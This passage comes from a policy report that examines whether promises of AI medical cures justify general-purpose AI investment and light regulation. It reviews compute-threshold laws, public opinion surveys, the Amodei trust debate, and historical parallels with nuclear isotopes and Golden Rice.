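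Wright's version is more careful, because drugs have already made some fatal cancers manageable. Since 2001, for example, pills have let most people with chronic myeloid leukaemia live for many years. Researchers can also check, for each type of cancer, whether this has happened again.

### A British and a European document

Britain's *AI for Science Strategy*, published in November 2025, came with up to £137 million and made drug discovery its first priority. That summer, the government had already promised up to £8 million to OpenBind, a group that will measure how hundreds of thousands of drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Like the RNA project in California, OpenBind is meant to produce data that narrow machine learning lacks.

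In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each planned to have about 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The Commission wrote that such models need extensive computing power "for breakthroughs in specific domains such as medicine or science". The announcement did not name a medical breakthrough that had required a model of that size, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 64 much weaker chips. The Commission assumed that larger models would help medicine, which may still turn out to be true.

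The British and EU documents differ because one is about science and the other is about data centres, not because Britain prefers data and the EU prefers chips. Britain has also promised to increase its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and in October 2025 the Commission published its own strategy for AI in science, with money for networks of researchers. A government writing about science can start with a scientific problem and ask what would solve it, but a government proposing data centres has to give a reason to build them.

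### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue if a model caused serious harm.

Legislators wrote in the bill's opening findings that AI, including generative AI, could bring benefits such as "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". They saw regulation as compatible with these benefits, but opponents thought the bill would put such uses at risk. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone, comparing it to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

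Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill considered only a model's size and cost and ignored how people used it, and he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also feared the bill would harm innovation that serves "the public good", which could include medicine, though he did not mention cures.

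Newsom's main objection depends on treating narrow and general systems separately. SB 1047 would not have covered AlphaFold or mammogram readers, so their successes were no argument against it. Anyone opposing the bill on medical grounds had to argue that the large models themselves would produce medical benefits and that the bill would delay them. That might have been true, but in 2024 there was little evidence about how much delay the required safety plans would cause.

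### Overriding the states

Technology companies and their allies in Washington have also tried to get federal law to override state rules on AI (pre-emption). Vice-President JD Vance made a more general argument in Paris in February 2025, when he predicted "countless revolutionary applications" in fields including health care and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

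In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill defined AI so broadly that, besides any state rules for the largest models, it would probably have blocked a California law that stops health insurers from letting software alone deny a patient's treatment. The umbrella term helped supporters in a new way, because one clause could protect every product labeled AI, including software that patients wanted states to control.

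The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The vote doesn't clearly show what senators thought of AI or its benefits, since even Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Later that month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which predicts that AI will help Americans "manufacture new drugs" and also advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, mainly citing competition with other countries and the burden of 50 different sets of rules.

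Nobody can yet show that the promise of cures changed any of these outcomes. Newsom did not rely on it when he vetoed SB 1047, senators voted against pre-emption despite hearing it, and Congress rejected the $1.2 billion despite the new emphasis on health. The promise may still have had an effect that votes do not reveal, such as making officials friendlier to the industry before anyone drafted a bill. To find out, a researcher could look for the promise in lobbyists' letters and officials' private notes, then check whether officials who heard it more often were more likely to change their positions.

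### Faster drug approval

Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have asked for changes to drug regulation. In a 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, quoted by Transformer, Amodei predicts that there will soon be many treatments "that work really well out of the blue", and asks regulators not to be too sceptical of them. He wants a fast track for high-quality drug candidates. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a manifesto asking the US government to streamline how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators test and approve treatments.

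This argument doesn't depend on the successes of narrow systems. If a drug works, it makes no difference to the patient whether AlphaFold, Claude or a chemist designed it. But regulators would be acting on a forecast that future drugs will be unusually good, and they can already respond when one is. Since 2012 the FDA has given extra help to companies developing drugs that look much better than existing treatments in early trials. Since 1992 it has granted "accelerated approval" based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, as long as the company later confirms that patients do better.

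Accelerated approval of cancer drugs illustrates the risk. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that, of 46 such approvals in place for more than five years, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. Some of the other treatments may have helped patients, but many people with cancer took drugs that nobody had shown would extend or improve their lives. Better drugs would reduce this risk, as Amodei argues, but relaxing the standard before they arrive would increase it.

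According to Transformer, Amodei wants trials to demand less, while Ruxandra Teslo wants early trials in people to be faster and more numerous. Teslo's reform would be worth doing even if drugs designed with AI turned out to be no better than others. Both want regulators to accept more early signs of benefit. AI might help identify these signs, but researchers would still need trials to check them.

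### Laws based on computing power

Some laws distinguish general-purpose AI from the narrow systems whose successes are used to promote it. They impose duties on general-purpose models, and legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which ones. The last column of the table compares each threshold with the computation DeepMind needed to train one AlphaFold 2 model, which was at most about 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

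| Rule | What it covers | Threshold in operations | Multiple of AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, revoked in January 2025 | Any model | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 13,000 |
| The same order | Models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 13 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> | About 1,300 |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Models costing over $100 million to train | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 13,000 |
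| California's SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 13,000 |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 focuses on transparency. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of "general-purpose model".

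Legislators reused the finding about medicine, wildfires and climate in the preamble of SB 53, but replaced "generative artificial intelligence" with "foundation models". Forecasters have so far relied mostly on specialised systems for wildfires and weather. A definition a few paragraphs later therefore excludes most of the systems behind the promised benefits.

The EU distinguishes narrow from general-purpose models more explicitly. Under its AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a model trained only to predict weather as an example of one that is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took. The Act also exempts AI that developers build solely for scientific research. It regulates software that reads mammograms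 as a medical product whose errors could hurt patients, regardless of how much computation the software took.

Narrow systems can also be harmful, and the Biden order reflected that. Its threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one because such a model might help somebody design a dangerous virus. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and would have exceeded the biological threshold.

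The amount of computation used to train a general-purpose model is also becoming a worse guide to what it can do. Most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so they may fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, although they are far more capable than the models legislators had in mind. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety plan if any of its models, such as Mythos, exceeded that threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of them.

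### The campaign for specialised tools

Opponents of superintelligence use narrow successes to argue against building it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, signed it. The accompanying text begins by accepting that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

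Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, set out a fuller proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would let companies build systems with only one or two of these. AlphaFold is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous, so it would be allowed. He also proposes a legal limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model, which is at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

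Unlike the companies, the campaigners don't need to show that AlphaFold resembles a chatbot, because they cite narrow systems as evidence for building more narrow systems. They do need to show that specialised tools can deliver most of the benefits people hope for, and AlphaFold is only one example, from a field with unusually good data. If curing some diseases requires a system that can plan experiments across many fields, a ban could delay those cures. The campaigners would reply that the delay is worth it if superintelligence might be catastrophic.

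The boundary between narrow and general AI is also getting harder to draw. In August 2026, Claude ran a set of specialised models to design proteins. Each model was the kind of tool the campaigners support, but Claude, which chose and operated them, was a general and fairly autonomous system. Legislators who adopted Aguirre's proposal would have to decide how much of this kind of use to allow.

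## Do promises of medical benefit win public trust?

Companies and officials who promise cures usually also want the public to accept something, such as a data centre or light regulation. Surveys show fairly clearly that most people approve of AI in medical research. There is less evidence that this approval extends to general-purpose models and their makers, and very little on whether hearing promises of cures changes people's opinions.

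### Medicine is one of the more popular uses of AI

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults on how big a role AI should play in various activities. For developing new medicines, 31% wanted AI to play a big role and 35% a small one. Support was only slightly higher for using AI to forecast the weather and find financial crime, and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% wanted AI to help develop medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school education or less.

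The same people were much more pessimistic about AI in general. Half said its increased use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which covers 3,488 adults, reports that those figures were 52% and 9% a year later.

Americans also expect more from AI in medicine than from AI as a whole. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44% of adults surveyed in August 2024 thought AI would have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 17% expected a positive effect on the country. Among AI experts, the figures were 84% and 56%.

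For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight separate uses of AI. These included software that estimates cancer risk from a scan and general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT. Two years earlier, they had asked about six of the uses, though not about language models, and people thought the benefits outweighed the concerns for five of the six. By 2024 people thought so for only three, including the cancer software. Even so, 64% worried that people using the cancer software would rely on it too much and lose their professional judgement.

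People are less comfortable with AI as it gets closer to a doctor's decisions. In Ipsos' *Health AI polling* (2025), 61% of people were comfortable with AI reminding patients to book appointments. For AI helping to diagnose diseases from test results, 45% were comfortable and 29% were uncomfortable.

The wording of the question also matters. The behavioural scientist Michael Sobolev and the psychologist Patrycja Sleboda studied attitudes to AI in cancer diagnosis using two nationally representative surveys. Only 17% of people trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. But ecancer reports that when the researchers described a real system that looks for early signs of cancer in images of the cervix, most people saw great potential in it and were more excited than afraid. Sobolev concluded that learning about real examples can help to build trust. That may be right, but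 the two surveys asked different things, and someone can be excited about a screening tool without thinking it is as good as a doctor.

### Trust in the companies

People who approve of medical AI do not necessarily trust the companies that build general-purpose models. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. Fortune (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

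If the 2025 and 2026 samples are comparable, at least a quarter of US adults both want AI to help develop medicines (66%) and lack confidence in the companies (59%). These views are compatible, because someone can want better drugs without trusting OpenAI, and a question about AI in drug development does not specify whose AI or what kind.

Medicine also seems to count for little in people's overall judgement of AI. A quarter of US adults in the June 2025 survey rated its benefits for society as high. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked 687 of them for the main reason, 13% mentioned health, medicine or scientific research, and 41% mentioned efficiency. So about 3% of US adults both rated AI's benefits as high and gave medicine or science as the main reason.

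The promise of cures does not address most of the fears people describe about AI. Of the 57% who rated AI's risks as high, 27% mentioned damage to human abilities and relationships, 18% mentioned false information and 17% mentioned losing control of AI. Cures would not prevent job losses either, and by June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

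Another problem with relying on medical successes to win support is that patients rarely see them. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 16% of US adults said a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure. A woman may never learn that software helped to read her mammogram. But 81% wanted their provider to tell them about AI that analyses scans, so hospitals could make the successes more visible by telling patients, though some of those patients would dislike the use of AI.

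Polls since 2021 give little sign that promises of medical benefit have won public trust in AI. In those five years, DeepMind released its protein structure predictions for free, two of its scientists won a Nobel Prize, and a large trial showed that AI could cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Over the same period, the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI halved, from 18% to 9%. Most of the rise in the share who were more concerned than excited came between 2022 and 2023, when it went from 38% to 52%, just after ChatGPT appeared. These trends can't rule out that opinion would have been even worse without the medical news.

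### Testing the message itself

Researchers can test whether messages about AI cures persuade people by choosing at random who receives which message. If a survey found that people who had heard about these cures liked AI better, that would not show that the message persuaded them, since enthusiasts pay more attention to such news.

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey published in December 2023, includes an experiment in which people chose between two possible uses of AI, each with particular risks and benefits. The use itself generally mattered more to their choices than the risks or benefits attached to it. People were particularly positive about AI that detects cancer or identifies people who need financial help, and they disliked AI that marks homework. They were less put off by a risk when there was a clear plan for reducing it.

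If people respond mainly to what a technology is used for, mentioning a distant benefit such as progress against cancer may do little to make a data centre popular, because people would still be judging the data centre. The experiment did not test this, however. It presented cancer detection as one of the uses to be judged, rather than as a promise about some other technology.

In three experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. So a few headlines can change opinions about AI, at least immediately after people read them. Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another, not whether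 promises of cures create trust.

Neither experiment isolates the medical promise or measures its effect on support for data centres. An experiment that did both would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign each person to read one of five versions of a short article about a proposed data centre.

| Version | What the article adds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing beyond the cost, the size and the local jobs | A baseline |
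| B | A specialised program helps radiologists to find more breast cancers | Measures the effect of a narrow success |
| C | The company's chief executive expects AI to cure most cancers within ten years | Measures the effect of the promise |
| D | Both the success and the promise | Shows whether the success makes the promise more persuasive |
| E | The same as D, plus a sentence explaining that the mammogram program is a different kind of system from the models the data centre would train | Shows whether D works only because readers confuse the two |

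Everyone would then say whether they supported the data centre, whether they wanted stricter rules for large models, how far they trusted the company, and whether they would let software help read their scans. Comparing D with E is the most direct test of a borrowed promise. If support for the data centre dropped once readers knew that the systems were different, the shared name had won the extra support. If it did not drop, readers either had already understood the difference or did not think it mattered.

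When about half of people support something, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two versions with 80% reliability takes about 1,600 people per version, or 8,000 for all five, which is fewer than in Hoes and Gilardi's study. The researchers should ask participants again a few weeks later, because the effects of a single article often fade. They should also show some participants an opponent's reply, since voters usually hear both sides.

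### Votes and habits

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

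Most of these voters did not accept the data centres, whatever they had heard about AI and cancer. But the votes are weak evidence of whether people trust the promise of a cure. Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and they are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many residents already object. Residents also live with the problems their own data centre causes, whereas a cure would help people everywhere. A voter who believed Altman's claim about ten gigawatts could therefore vote no and hope that another town would vote yes.

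Nobody knows how the votes would have gone if no one had promised a cure. It would help to compare campaigns in which the developer talked about medicine with similar campaigns in which it did not. But this could mislead, because developers might bring up medicine only when they were already losing.

Use of AI is also a poor guide to trust in it. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and 20% have asked one for medical advice, yet public sentiment did not improve. Many people evidently use products made by companies they distrust, as they do with banks and airlines.

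### "Actually curing cancer"

Amodei has promised cures more often than almost anyone, but he has also said that the promise no longer works on the public. He said this on 15 August 2026 in an argument on X with the technology investor Gavin Baker. Baker blamed AI leaders for the public's mistrust, saying that years of warnings had frightened people. The Chinese news article *治好癌症，大家就会相信AI？* (NetEase, 2026) reports that Baker also said groups opposing data centres would probably use clips of Amodei's speeches in their advertisements.

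Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI and that this was a big problem, but not that the warnings had caused it. In the main paragraph, which the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He wrote that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win them back. He called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and wrote that most people think it deceptive, but that "actually curing cancer" would win their trust.

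In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that Amodei conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He mentioned "early glimmers" of what could become incredible results in biology, but said he would avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks until there were real achievements.

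Angel Brodin, who works on applied AI at OpenAI, replied that drug companies keep delivering medical advances yet remain among the least trusted businesses, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. She wrote that people will also judge AI companies on their prices, lobbying and openness, and on who gets access, shares in the gains and ends up with power.

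Polls support Brodin's point about drug companies. Gallup found in August 2023, less than three years after the first COVID vaccines, that 18% of Americans had a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry and 60% had a negative one. Amodei's father died of hepatitis C, according to NetEase, and the drug that came too late for him is a good example of Brodin's point. Gilead began selling sofosbuvir in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course, and the Senate Finance Committee spent 18 months investigating the price. The drug cured patients and saved many lives, but Gilead became notorious for the price.

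This suggests that a cure would not be enough to win public trust without the things on Brodin's list, but it does not prove Amodei wrong. People might trust drug companies even less if their drugs did not work, and an AI company that cured a common cancer and sold the treatment cheaply could well become popular.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also replied, writing that the only way forward was AI that is "widely available, shared, and open". Anthropic does not release the weights of its best models, the numbers set during training that others would need to run the models themselves. The biologist Keith Robison said that anyone who claims AI will cure most diseases in five to ten years is engaged in magical thinking that cruelly misleads patients.

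Nobody in the exchange seems to have produced evidence that most people think the promise is deceptive, though a survey could easily ask them. Answers to the closest question in the June 2025 survey suggest the opposite, if anything. Only 21% thought people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% thought they had made it out to be a smaller deal and another 36% thought the descriptions were about right. Some who chose "smaller" may have been thinking of AI's dangers, so their answers don't necessarily show that they believe in the promised cures.

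The evidence on Baker's theory is mixed. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when prominent scientists and executives began warning that AI could cause human extinction, but ChatGPT arrived at the same time and may also explain the increase. Only about one adult in ten rated the risks as high and mentioned control of AI as the reason. But Amodei's best-known warning was about the loss of white-collar jobs, and most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs.

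Amodei kept making the forecast. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes another of his posts from about that time, in which he wrote that curing most human disease would probably be possible in five to ten years, "as crazy as it may sound". In November he told investors that cancer would be gone within a decade, the roadshow claim that Constantin covered. His position is consistent if he thinks the forecast is true but useless as advertising. Still, members of the public who see the video cannot easily tell a sincere forecast from the kind of marketing he rejected in August.

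### Could distrust spread to medical tools?

General-purpose AI may benefit from the reputation of mammogram software because both are called AI. For the same reason, distrust of chatbots could spread to mammogram software, which would be unfair to the radiologists and patients who had nothing to do with the promises of medical benefit.

The best evidence that one AI system's failure can make people expect others to fail comes from 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, published by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung in 2023. Participants read about a mistake made by a government algorithm or by a human official. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake to other algorithms than from the official's mistake to other people. The researchers found that this happened because people think AI systems are more alike than human beings are. However, the experiments concerned failures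 in public services, and a broken promise about cancer might not have the same effect on people's expectations of hospital software.

In the British surveys, people's concern about most of the listed uses of AI rose between 2022 and 2024, while their view of the benefits stayed about the same. This could mean that unease about AI in general was affecting judgements of particular tools. But most people still thought the cancer software was worth having, so any such effect was limited.

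Pew Research Center (2026) found that American adults who are more concerned about AI are far less likely to ask a chatbot about their health than those who are more excited. Chatbots are general-purpose systems, so this is weak evidence about whether the same people would refuse a scan read by specialised software.

Sobolev and Sleboda found that people who had used AI tools such as ChatGPT were more excited about AI in health care and trusted it more. Sleboda took this as evidence that even a little exposure can make people more comfortable. But the users had chosen to try ChatGPT, perhaps because they already liked technology. The data also seem to be a few years old, since only 20.9% of the sample had used ChatGPT, compared with 44% of US adults by February 2026. Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots, yet the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited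 about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

Little research has tested how hype in other sciences affects public trust. Zubin Master and David Resnik observed in 2013 that many scholars say hype about biotechnology destroys public trust, but few had tested it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about what a system can do that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. By that definition, a prediction that AI will cure all disease in a decade is hype even if it later comes true. Thais argues that hype exposes people to harmful products, narrows research and misleads policy makers. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure any effect on trust.

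Thais also shows that narrow systems are hyped. Developers have sold programs that supposedly detect criminality from a person's face, and disease predictors that work in one hospital may fail in another. Some distrust of narrow machine learning is therefore reasonable and not due only to chatbots.

In 2008 the communication researcher Jakob Jensen reported an experiment in which readers of news stories about cancer research found scientists more trustworthy when the stories included the limitations of the work, especially when the scientists themselves pointed them out. If the same is true of AI, Altman's "maybe" helped him more than the headlines that left it out.

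The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Huffington quotes, worries that forecasts of cures within five or ten years set expectations for AI too high. Hospitals cannot control these forecasts, but their notices might tell patients that a program trained only on mammograms will mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to check, instead of just announcing that the hospital uses AI. A hospital could test whether the more specific wording keeps distrust of chatbots from spreading to medical tools by assigning the two notices at random and comparing how many patients decline to have the software used.

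## What happened when earlier technologies were promoted this way?

Nobody can check Amodei's forecast of cures before 2036, but people promoted several older technologies in much the same way, long enough ago to compare the promises with the results. Advocates of nuclear energy and of genetically modified (GM) crops each used one humane application to win goodwill for a much larger commercial programme, a tactic close to a borrowed promise. Advocates of the Human Genome Project, gene therapy and stem cells promised cures directly. For each technology, one can ask which benefit advocates cited, which programme they were promoting, what money or rules followed, when the benefit came, and what happened to public trust.

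A benefit may come from the programme long after the promised date, or from other work that would have gone ahead anyway. Promoters are tempted to claim credit for both, but only the first kind counts in the programme's favour.

### Isotopes and nuclear power

On 2 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima, dozens of reporters crowded around a stage in front of a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to watch the US government send out its first shipment of radioisotopes. Engineers had built the reactor for the atomic bomb project. Radioisotopes are radioactive variants of ordinary elements. Doctors can follow them through the body by their radiation, or use the radiation to kill tumours. The historian Angela Creager (2009), in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*, describes the shipments as the government's way of showing that atomic energy would bring peacetime benefits.

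The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the reactors in 1947. It subsidised the isotopes and encouraged doctors to use them, according to the magazine Distillations. It favoured medicine partly because the public thought of medicine as peaceful and of physics as military. President Truman announced the first exports in a message to a cancer congress in St Louis, and foreign recipients used about 90% of the isotopes for treatment or research on the body. The commissioners also hoped that exports would help the United States obtain uranium ore and learn about nuclear work abroad, since recipients had to open their laboratories to visiting scientists.

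Critics later held the Atomic Energy Commission to its medical justification for exporting radioisotopes. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper attacked the Commission for sending radioactive iron to a Norwegian defence laboratory for research on steel that might be useful in jet engines. He said this broke the promise that the exports were for medicine and biology.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that experts apply atomic energy to farming and medicine, and especially to supplying electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world". In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" and that people would live longer "as disease yields". In 1947 Strauss had cast the Commission's only vote against exporting isotopes.

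A 1954 law let private companies own reactors. In 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident and promised up to $500 million of public money to cover damage beyond the companies' insurance. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened the same year. Nobody can say how much the isotopes contributed to these changes, because Congress also wanted to keep up with the Soviet Union and Britain, which were building their own power reactors.

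The medical benefits were real and came early. Canadian doctors began treating cancer with cobalt-60 from a Canadian research reactor in 1951. By 1955 the Commission had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments of radioisotopes, according to the publisher's summary of Creager's (2013) *Life Atomic*. Princeton University's *Beyond the bomb* (2014) lists other results that she traces to the isotopes, including diagnostic tests that doctors still use and an understanding of how plants photosynthesize. Hospitals now use the isotope technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year. Most of it comes from a handful of research reactors, so medicine did not need the power stations, though some Canadian power stations do make cobalt-60.

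Isotopes did less well in industry. *The "Bounties of Our New Servant"*, an article on their economic history, finds that getting industry to adopt them was harder than planners had expected, because people were becoming more aware of the risks of radiation.

Nuclear electricity came late and was never too cheap to meter. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the 1990s and is now about 9%. Its largest health benefit may be the air pollution it prevented, which Eisenhower did not mention. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, assuming that utilities would otherwise have burned coal and gas.

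The medical use of isotopes did not keep the public from losing trust in nuclear technology. Three months after Eisenhower's speech, an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and fear of fallout grew. According to a Physics Today review of *Life Atomic*, quoted by Chicago Reference, people came to see radioisotopes, once hailed as a cure for cancer, as a potential poison. In the 1980s hospitals renamed "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging" MRI, largely because the word "nuclear" frightened patients, even though the technique uses no radioactivity.

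Distrust probably damaged the nuclear industry less than cost did. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

### Golden Rice and genetically modified crops

In January 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues reported that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene in the part of the grain that people eat. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A can blind or kill malnourished children. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the early research, and the inventors wanted poor farmers to have the seed without paying for the technology.

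The GM crops already on sale were mostly soybeans, maize and cotton that resisted insects or survived weedkiller. They helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit. Golden Rice was a much better advertisement for the technology. In his 2001 column *The Great Yellow Hype*, the journalist Michael Pollan wrote that the industry had budgeted $50 million to advertise Golden Rice's future benefits, and suggested that the rice might be the "first purely rhetorical technology".

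Some claims about Golden Rice were impossibly high. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *GM Golden Rice could save a million kids a year* that President Clinton said the rice could save 40,000 lives a day. That is 14.6 million lives a year, but only about ten million children under five died of all causes in 2000. An executive at the seed company Zeneca said that each month of delay meant 50,000 blind children, or 600,000 a year. The World Health Organization estimated that lack of vitamin A blinded 250,000 to 500,000 children a year in total.

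The Rockefeller Foundation's president, Gordon Conway, wrote that "the public-relations uses of golden rice have gone too far", though he still supported the research. Paul Brown reported in the Guardian (*GM rice promoters 'have gone too far'*, 2001) that supporters of GM crops around the world had used golden rice to justify the technology. In an article reposted by AgBioWorld, Potrykus wrote that he hoped more projects of this kind would improve public opinion of GM crops. But he wanted public institutions to run them, because people found the industry's press releases about feeding the poor disingenuous.

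Pollan objected that a child of 11 would have to eat 15 pounds of the cooked rice every day to get enough vitamin A, which was a fair criticism of the first version. In 2005 scientists at Syngenta, Zeneca's successor, produced rice with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, which would cut Pollan's figure to about two-thirds of a pound. The variety that breeders later took to the Philippines has less beta-carotene than the best of those lines, and its developers expected it to supply 30 to 50% of a young child's average vitamin A requirement.

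Advocates usually blame the long delay after that on regulators and on groups such as Greenpeace. Stone and Glover, who studied rice farming in the Philippines, put more of the blame on the rice itself. *Disembedding grain* (2016) reports that breeders had not yet managed to put the trait into varieties that yielded well enough for Philippine farmers. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, which describes their survey of more than 115 farmers, they call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". Stone had argued that Golden Rice deserved a chance, so he was not simply an opponent. Strict rules may also have slowed the field tests that breeders needed, and the two causes are hard to separate.

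According to PhilRice, the government institute that developed Golden Rice in the Philippines, the country became the first to approve commercial growing in July 2021, after regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice safe to eat. Farmers began planting in seven provinces. Then 14 opponents went to court, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views on health and the environment (The Star's *'Golden rice' production blocked over safety fears* (2024)). The ruling also stopped a GM eggplant that resists insects. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still pending, according to ANU's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026), published in April by the Australian university where one of the project's leaders works.

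GM crops did not depend on Golden Rice's success. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that Philippine farmers grew 741,000 hectares of GM maize in 2025, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. In April 2026 the country also approved a different GM rice with more iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an article from ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology. Golden Rice did not open Europe to GM crops. Farmers in the European Union still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize.

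Meanwhile, surveys found that the share of young Philippine children lacking vitamin A fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, which Stone and Glover credit to conventional nutrition programmes. The share was back at about 20% in 2013, so the rice might still help, but nobody knows how much because so few people have eaten it.

Advocates did not win the public's trust either. In a Pew survey of 20 countries, published in 2020, a median of 48% of people thought GM foods unsafe and 13% thought them safe, although the US National Academies of Sciences had found no greater risk from GM foods than from conventional ones. A well-publicised trial, in which researchers fed Golden Rice to Chinese schoolchildren without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified, probably made matters worse. The journal retracted the paper in 2015. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving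 Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, among 333 Filipino adults, the strongest predictors of willingness to eat the rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. Advertising blindness figures to Americans addressed neither concern.

### The Human Genome Project

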